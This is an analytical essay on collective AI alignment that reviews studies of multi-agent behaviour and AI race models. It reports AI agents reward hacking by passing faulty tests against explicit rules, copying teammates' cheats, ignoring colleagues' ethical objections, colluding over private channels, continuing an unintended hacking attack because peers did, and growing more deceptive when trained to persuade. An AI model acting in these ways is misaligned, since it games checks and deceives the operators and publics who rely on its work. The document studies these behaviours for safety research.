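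*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations built from the same model. The main model was Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow a published constitution, a statement of how the model should behave. In ten of the twelve tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a software team built a program. In every task, a business goal conflicted with ethics. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern worked by email. The single agent got the same brief, a list of the roles and instructions to simulate the discussion by itself.

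On a seven-point ethics scale based on the constitution, the organisations scored 2.92 points lower than the single agents. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals receive a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. The graders were language models, but human raters who did not know where each proposal came from also rated the single agents' proposals higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations' proposals.

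The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work, and an agent that only had to make financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails.

The organisations also scored much higher on business goals, so they better served a client who cared only about profit. They count as less aligned because Shen and colleagues measure alignment against the developer's constitution. On Christiano's definition, whether they are aligned depends on whether the operator is the client or Anthropic, though few clients would want a plan that regulators would punish.

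With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics penalty for working as an organisation fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consultancy tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients for sepsis. But it stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news articles, where false stories drew more views. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap between organisations and single agents, although with one of them even the single agents scored low. A better-aligned model can therefore make a group behave better, but not in every task.

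Agents with a shared goal might also form factions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams a joint task, such as dividing up software jobs, and let two randomly chosen members talk on a private channel without telling them to collude. Across 19 models, a language model that graded the messages rated collusive talk about half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than in teams without the channel.

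However, the pair's actions did not reliably change. The pair gained some advantage over its teammates in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce, and the average gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect collusion, since pairs told to maximise their own joint reward gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain without such instructions when Nakamura and colleagues ran it more times, but they had picked it for the extra runs because its first result was high.

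Großmann cites this study as evidence that private communication can lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and reduce collective performance, though he adds that collusive talk doesn't always lead to collusive actions. The results support his caveat better than his main claim, because the agents had a single shared goal and harmless instructions, and they generally kept working toward that goal.

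### Agents that copy one another

The largest group effect comes from a study of cheating, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

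Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Cheating increased more once agents had a cheat to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

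Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads must depend heavily on the task.

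These agents served one operator, but they were not fully aligned to begin with, since some cheated alone despite an explicit rule. The word "accepted" also gave them evidence about what the operator would tolerate, and they often cited it as a reason to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. This is encouraging for the view that good individual alignment can protect a group, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. He also cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

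Something similar happened outside the laboratory in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann's description of an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but kept taking part. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Agents may also follow a majority when they have nothing to gain by it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose one for itself, with no memory of earlier steps. The probability of its choosing the first opinion closely followed a formula from the physics of magnets:

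P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The model's own bias towards the first opinion is *h*, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, *m* is −0.8, and the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. A group that starts there settles with more than 96% of its members holding the second opinion, although every member leans slightly towards the first. With this value of β, a group can get stuck like this whenever the bias *h* is below about 0.27.

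De Marzo and colleagues found that about 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen for the Gemini model they tested, and about 30% for the ChatGPT model. Outsiders could exploit this. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 and changed its opinion, which did not change back after they left.

The word "misalignment" is too strong for much of this. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, and the pairs of opinions they tested include cats versus dogs. A group that moves from cats to dogs has not harmed anyone or disobeyed an operator. The agents had no task and saw a list of opinions without arguments. Stronger preferences also survived opposing majorities. Groups running one of the Gemma models always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however large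 the initial majority against it. The study does not show whether a majority could talk a well-trained model out of a firm refusal to do harm.

### Agents with separate interests

One recent experiment is closer to the two-firm problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users, each with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. The users could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

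Together the four users needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve in each round. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept it healthy. In the harshest condition, it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so the agents had to save or contribute about 1.8 between them, a sixth of what they needed. They saved and contributed too little, and the reserve refilled more slowly as it fell below half full. It ended up effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs.

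Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that selfishness alone did not explain this result, although it looks like an ordinary collective action problem. They calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve without any agreement if they valued service in the next round 95% as much as service now. At 90%, they would have drained it, much as the models did.

The agents had therefore damaged their own later supply, which their instructions told them to protect. In Christiano's terms, that is closer to a mistake than to misalignment. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, but it did not help the other two models.

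In GovSim, a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language models also failed to preserve a renewable resource they managed together, such as a stock of fish. The 2026 models managed the energy reserve well when energy was plentiful but emptied it when energy was scarce, so the weakness remains. The two experiments differ too much to show how much models have improved. The strongest systems of 2026 might do better, because two of the three newer models were small versions and the main tests ran at low reasoning effort.

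Systems with different operators can also cooperate in ways that harm others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Each station gains by undercutting the others but all of them lose when everyone does it, so the algorithms helped the stations solve a collective action problem at motorists' expense.

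### Would better agents, or people, have done better?

Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on this point shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Vaid's agents were not perfectly aligned either, so the experiments cannot show that a group of perfectly aligned systems would misbehave. They do show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. Someone who saw gpt-5.6-luna cheat 7% of the time when tested alone would not have predicted that it would cheat 94% of the time in a group. This finding is the more useful one for a company deciding whether to deploy the imperfect systems it has.

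Perfect alignment would have helped more in some of these experiments than in others. In Vaid's task, an agent trying to do what its operator wanted would have reported the faulty test whatever its teammates did. Better alignment would therefore remove most of the problem, which fits Christiano's view. The energy agents were already trying to serve their users and mainly needed more foresight. Neither better alignment nor more foresight would have helped the two firms, because their advisers already had perfect loyalty and perfect judgement.

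None of the five experiments had a human team do the same work, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. There is indirect evidence for some of them. Shen and colleagues based their consultancy tasks on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, so companies run by people have given in to the same temptations, but those cases do not show how often other companies resisted. Vaid cites research showing that people, too, break rules more readily when they see signs that others have. The comparison would be hardest for the opinion experiment, because there is no right answer for a human group to reach, and for Colosseum, because nobody gave human pairs a private channel and measured how they used it.

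Human groups have a mixed record with shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues showed that communities can preserve them through monitoring and graduated penalties. The energy agents had neither and could not talk to one another, so a fair test would give human and AI groups the same institutions. The petrol stations are the closest thing to a comparison with earlier practice, and there motorists were worse off after the algorithms arrived while the stations were better off.

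Even if AI teams were no more fallible than human teams, they could still do more harm, because they can make far more decisions.

### A million decisions

We can also work Critch's calculation about a million operations in reverse, starting with a seemingly high reliability. Suppose a group of systems makes a million independent decisions and gets each one right with probability 0.9999. The group would make 100 errors on average, and its chance of making none would be 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44. Großmann likewise argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times.

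The calculation is alarming only if a single error can do lasting damage. If people can correct 999 of every 1,000 errors, the group makes an average of 0.1 irreversible errors and has about a 90% chance of making none.

Copies of one model are also unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose the million decisions fall into 1,000 types of situation, with 1,000 decisions of each type, and the model handles every decision of a given type in the same way. The probability of no errors then rises from almost nothing to about 90%, because there are only 1,000 separate chances to fail. But each failure now affects 1,000 decisions at once, so the average number of errors is still 100. This is better if a single error would be catastrophic, and worse if society can absorb scattered errors but not many at once.

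Errors can also cause other errors, as Vaid's agents showed. In a team of 16 agents that each cheat independently 7% of the time, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat, but the average number of cheats is only 1.1. If the record marks one cheat as accepted, and 94% of the agents that see it copy it, about 14 of the other 15 will cheat in the next round. A test that measured only the 7% rate would badly underestimate the harm.

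Checks reduce the risk of failure. If a reviewer catches 99% of the errors in the original example, one decision in a million still goes wrong, and the chance that no error gets through rises to 37%. A second reviewer that independently catches 99% of the remaining errors raises that chance to 99%. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the chance stays at 37%. Dung and Mai argue that safety techniques in general follow this pattern, since several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

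The danger is easy to miss because agents with the same weakness will agree with one another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that a supervisor may see several agents confidently reach the same conclusion and take this as proof that the work is sound. A less capable checker that fails in different ways, such as a different model or a person, may therefore add more safety than another copy of the best model.

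How a group shares its work also matters. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught nearly every cheat, but each rejected cheat stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before then. In one experiment with unlabelled submissions, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. An operator that runs the whole group can set up these safeguards alone. If the agents belong to rival companies, the companies must first agree on who may see the record, who may issue warnings and whose tests count.

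## Does cheaper alignment make a race safer?

Rival companies that cannot agree on shared tests still each decide how much to spend on safety. The alignment tax is the speed, money or capability a developer gives up to align a system. Much alignment research aims to lower this tax, in the hope that even a hurried developer will accept a small one. Whether a lower tax makes a race safer depends on how developers respond. They could keep their pace and build safer systems, or accept as much danger as before and move faster.

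### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

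A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, which they thought was close to the real situation in 2013. Suppose all *n* teams have safety *s* and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to the rival's by *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that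 case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. Because both teams cut precautions equally, neither gains an advantage, and each still wins half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. The teams are in much the same position as the two firms with loyal advisers.

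How safely teams act depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions, while weak ones take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader takes precautions up to that level and no further. For example, when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1), a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

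With µ equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra enmity both increase the danger here, and the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. But more teams can help when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that can be careful and still win. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

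The finding about ignorance weighs against having developers verify each other's progress, but later models give more support to openness. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, which summarises one of them, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of development, though it cautions against relying too much on any single model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. In the 2013 model, teams cannot agree to slow down, so they can use knowledge of a rival only for racing.

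Cheaper alignment raises µ in this model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If research halved the amount that precautions subtract from a team's score, the score would be *c* − *s*/2, which ranks the teams the same way as 2*c* − *s*. Halving that amount therefore has the same effect as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who start with µ equal to 1, doubling µ reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero if they know nothing, from 67% to 33% if each knows its own capability, and from 67% to 42% if everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues find that in every case risk falls as µ rises, until it reaches zero.

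That result is encouraging, but the model assumes that every team is building the same AI. In the model, then, a team cannot respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful AI that it would otherwise have been afraid to build.

### Spending safety on capability

Economists call this response risk compensation. The standard example is a driver who gets a safer car and drives it faster. *Notes on risk compensation* explains how it could work for a single AI developer with no rivals. Let *C* be the capability of the system the developer deploys and *S* the amount of safety work others have done. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* −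 *k*, if *S* > *k*.

Suppose *k* is 1. When *S* is also 1, the developer deploys nothing dangerous and everyone survives. When *S* is 2, it deploys a system with a capability of 1, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. When *S* is 4, capability is 3 and the chance is 47%. More safety work lowers the chance of survival further, towards 37%, because it leads the developer to take larger gambles. The developer is acting rationally, since each gamble is worth more to it than the last.

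The conclusion depends on always having something more powerful to deploy. If capability could not exceed 3, raising *S* from 4 to 8 would increase the chance of survival from 47% to 69%, and raising *S* to 30 would increase it to 90%. Aircraft seem to have followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so the first improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

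Evidence from other fields is mixed. A 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety, but many later studies of ordinary risks found little or no compensation. The evidence for compensation is strongest in NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can win the race. *Notes on risk compensation* leaves open how large the effect is for AI. NASCAR seems the closest comparison, at least while developers believe a small lead is worth a great deal.

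*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a rival by modelling two states that are trying to master a dangerous technology. Their knowledge grows by chance from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

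In one of their examples enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it. Working through their equations for the safest equilibrium gives these results:

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, and deploy weaker versions only if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
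| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version while the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy their most powerful versions | About 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful versions immediately | About 17% |
| 5% | Both deploy their most powerful versions immediately | About 5% |

A safety advance that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 21% to 16% therefore roughly quadruples the total chance of disaster. Research would have to cut that version's risk to about 5% to bring the total almost back to where it started.

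Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals already deploy the most powerful versions they have, so they cannot become less cautious. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on a web app for a related model, makes a similar point about companies in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A company that is already building the most capable system it practically can is at what the group calls a "performance boundary", and any safety improvement makes it safer. A company that holds back for safety reasons may respond to a small improvement by holding back less.

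Modeling Cooperation thinks competition could erase the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that total risk would rise only under restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely to do so in practice. That is a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast. However, Fudenberg and Koh's newer model has a result in the same direction as the table's. In that model, the two firms can race forever in equilibrium when the shared risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Fear of disaster helps restrain developers in these models, and alignment research reduces that fear.

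The models lead to different conclusions about whether a close race is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when the laggard catches up, because a losing state has more reason to gamble. This complicates the case for an American lead over China, since the lead could make China less cautious.

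### Halving the risk

The dispute between Christiano and Critch over release dates comes down to how much of an improvement in safety developers will give up to move faster. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and alignment research halves that risk at any given level of capability.

| Response to the research | Risk per developer | Total risk |
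|---|---|---|
| Developers keep their pace | 5% | 23% |
| Developers take half the benefit as speed | 7.5% | 32% |
| Developers deploy as soon as risk reaches 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Developers keep their pace, but five more can now afford to compete | 5% | 40% |

Before the research, the total was also 41%. Christiano expects something like the first response. Critch thinks reliability determines when companies deploy, which suggests the third response, in which the same danger arrives earlier. The last line follows from Critch and Krueger's expectation that successful methods will spread. Even if no existing developer took more risk, doubling the number of developers would cancel nearly all of the gain.

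Christiano found Critch's position hard to reconcile with the production web, where companies knowingly accept worse alignment because it makes them more productive. Companies that make this trade should choose more alignment when it requires giving up less productivity. Critch replied that he had meant a threshold. He expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to maintain or increase their own competitive advantage, a lower standard than being safe for humanity. The two men left the question open, partly because companies' plans are confidential.

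Critch's clarification suggests that different kinds of alignment research could have different effects. A company's threshold can only reflect failures that the company notices and cares about. If a coding assistant keeps deleting customers' files, fixing the fault may bring its release forward by months. Removing a danger that the company's tests don't measure would lower the risk without changing the release date. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly favours research whose benefits developers underestimate. It also favours making systems safer if companies would release them anyway, over enabling the release of systems they would have held back. However, a developer has little reason to adopt an underestimated method if it doesn't know what the method is for.

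Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a "rushed reasonable developer", which values both safety and usefulness and chooses the best combination available. Such a developer might take some of the benefit as safety and some as usefulness, as in the second line of the table. Redwood Research thinks this model is very useful for describing some decisions but poor for describing those that depend mostly on whether an action is politically feasible. There, a safety method that sacrifices less usefulness might still go unused.

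*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment with more than 300 people. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Each Safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

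If people compensated strongly for risk, those facing a maximum risk of 60% should have chosen Unsafe more often than those facing 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against strong risk compensation, because both risks are very high, the 10% group looked somewhat less careful, and the players risked only their own payoffs. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so, and that those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If this pattern holds for companies, cheaper alignment could reduce a careful developer's temptation to cut corners by letting it keep up, an effect mostly missing from the models above.

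There is less evidence about AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for making chatbots do what people ask, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. This fits Critch's view, but nobody knows what the companies would have released without the method. A commenter objected that developers were showing hardly any restraint, so they had little caution to give up and safety work was simply good. The post's author agreed that safety concerns were not holding developers back much, but expected that to change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. By 2026 some companies were choosing to delay models, so better safety methods could now undo more restraint.

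Developers therefore seem likely to offset some of a safety advance by taking more risk, though probably not all of it. They need time to respond to the advance, and the risk is lower in the meantime. A limit on capability would also stop them from using the advance to build a more dangerous system, so alignment research and an agreement on pacing are worth more together than either would be alone.

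### When winning an audience costs honesty

Competition can also change how well aligned a system is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing versions, and an OpenAI model simulated 20 people choosing between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons.

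Another OpenAI model checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content. The headline sales and election figures in El and Zou's summary combine gains and harms from different training runs. The table below compares each model before and after training with text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain | False or misleading texts before | After |
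|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Populist campaign rhetoric and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. Real people seemed to share some of the simulated audience's tastes. In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches, human participants preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time.

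El and Zou found this even though no operator was malicious and nobody asked the models to deceive. But most of the texts stayed honest, and the models were much smaller than the leading systems of the time. Dishonesty and success also didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but barely increased sales.

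The training didn't penalise false statements, but a company could add a penalty. The cost would depend on why the false pitches worked. If training introduced errors that customers didn't care about, better alignment methods could remove them cheaply. But if customers bought a product because of a false claim, an honest seller would lose those sales however good its engineers were. A law against false advertising could solve that problem by making every seller give up the same advantage, and alignment research would still help sellers comply with it.

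### Why some models cheat far more than others

Released models also differ widely in how often they reward hack, meaning they pass the check on a task without properly doing the task. The security startup Gray Swan tests for this in the public tracker of AI hazards it launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

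A second benchmark, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found higher rates of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% to 78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The exact rate depends on the test, but both benchmarks show a large gap between developers.

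The highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker is nearly 80 times the lowest, which suggests that the market does not hold every company to the same reliability threshold. If it did, models should cheat at similar rates when companies release them. Companies could still have separate thresholds, or thresholds for things that customers notice more. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less than before, so those companies have not used all of their progress to move faster. That fits Christiano's expectation, though the companies may also have reduced cheating because customers will pay for code that works.

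A lower cheating rate may not reduce the total amount of cheating if people respond by giving the agent more tasks. An agent that cheats on 4% of 1,000 daily tasks cheats 40 times a day. If its successor cheats on only 0.8% of tasks but people trust it with 5,000 a day, it also cheats 40 times a day. Each failure may also do more harm if people have given the agent more important work.

The gaps between developers could exist because some don't know how to train their models not to cheat, or because they know how but lack the incentive and spend their effort elsewhere. The models often seem to recognize that they shouldn't cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that cheated showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more confusion in later models. When asked about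 their attempts to cheat, they described them as wrong less than half the time, and some may have honestly misunderstood the rules. Clearer instructions can therefore help, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes cheat in violation of instructions that they mention in their own reasoning.

The effect on the race depends on what developers know, and the choice of training method seems to explain much of the difference in how often models cheat. Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check that they can pass without doing the task. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a version of its V3 model, which exploited the tasks less often. AISI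 likewise concluded, in a passage quoted by The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, that how much a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including alignment training, and not only on its raw capability.

Somebody therefore knows how to train a model that seldom cheats on tests like these, but others may not. The leading companies compete with one another, so a company that has found a good method may have no incentive to share it with its rivals. In that case, publicly funded alignment research could help by making an equivalent method available to all.

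Google's results make lack of skill a less likely explanation. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon models did best on the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. Google evidently has capable safety engineers, and may have given prompt injection and cheating different priorities. But the 62.8% cheating rate is for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an earlier generation than Argon and Carbon, so Google may since have learned how to reduce cheating.

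Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". Publishing the rates helps customers avoid models that cheat, which gives developers more reason to fix the problem but doesn't teach them how. If the worst-ranked developers improve quickly without any new method becoming public, they probably lacked incentive. If they try and fail until somebody publishes a method, they needed the knowledge that alignment research provides.

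## Can aligned systems do the coordinating?

Companies in a race might be able to have aligned AI systems negotiate agreements for them. If each company had a system that was much better than people at bargaining, the systems might find deals that their operators had missed or thought impossible. Alignment research would then help with collective action problems by providing aligned negotiators.

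### Kosoy's argument

Vanessa Kosoy made a version of this case in the comments on Critch's 2021 post about the production web. She first reconstructed his view, which is that aligning a system always makes it somewhat less capable, so companies under pressure will keep giving up alignment unless their systems can strike deals to protect it. Systems that are good at striking deals would also be more profitable, so companies will want them once researchers know how to build them, and governments will only have to restrain the few that irrationally refuse. On this view, research on cooperation could prevent the catastrophe.

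Kosoy saw merit in this but doubted that people had to do the research themselves. Her reply went roughly as follows:

1. An operator whose aligned system is bad at cooperating can ask it to design a successor that is good at it.
2. A system that is bad at cooperating has its own reason to become good at it, as long as it sees even a small chance that its peers will do the same.
3. It is therefore plausible that people only need to solve single-single alignment, and that cooperation will follow.

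The second premise holds only for conditional cooperation. In the original two-firm game, a firm that simply became careful would lose a point whatever its rival did. A conditional cooperator is an adviser that recommends care only after checking that the rival's adviser is a conditional cooperator too. If both advisers are conditional cooperators, each firm gets 3. Otherwise both firms are fast and get 2, as before. If the check is perfect, making its adviser a conditional cooperator is worthwhile for a firm whenever the probability *q* that its rival has done the same is above zero.

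This changes if the check is imperfect and wrongly approves an unconverted adviser with probability *e*. A converted firm then risks being careful alone, while an unconverted one might fool a converted rival and collect 4. Converting is better only if *q* is greater than *e*/(1 − *e*). That threshold is just over 1% for an error rate of 1% and 43% for an error rate of 30%. At an error rate of 50%, converting is never better. Kosoy's "small probability" therefore assumes that AI systems can reliably check one another.

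Under the first premise, people must judge whether the successor is any good. In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that leaders might only be able to judge a system's skill at handling conflict after a successful research programme on cooperation. Researchers might need to build simulations to test the system and tools to inspect how it reasons about other systems. People would then still have to do some of the work that Kosoy hoped to delegate.

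### A research programme for cooperation

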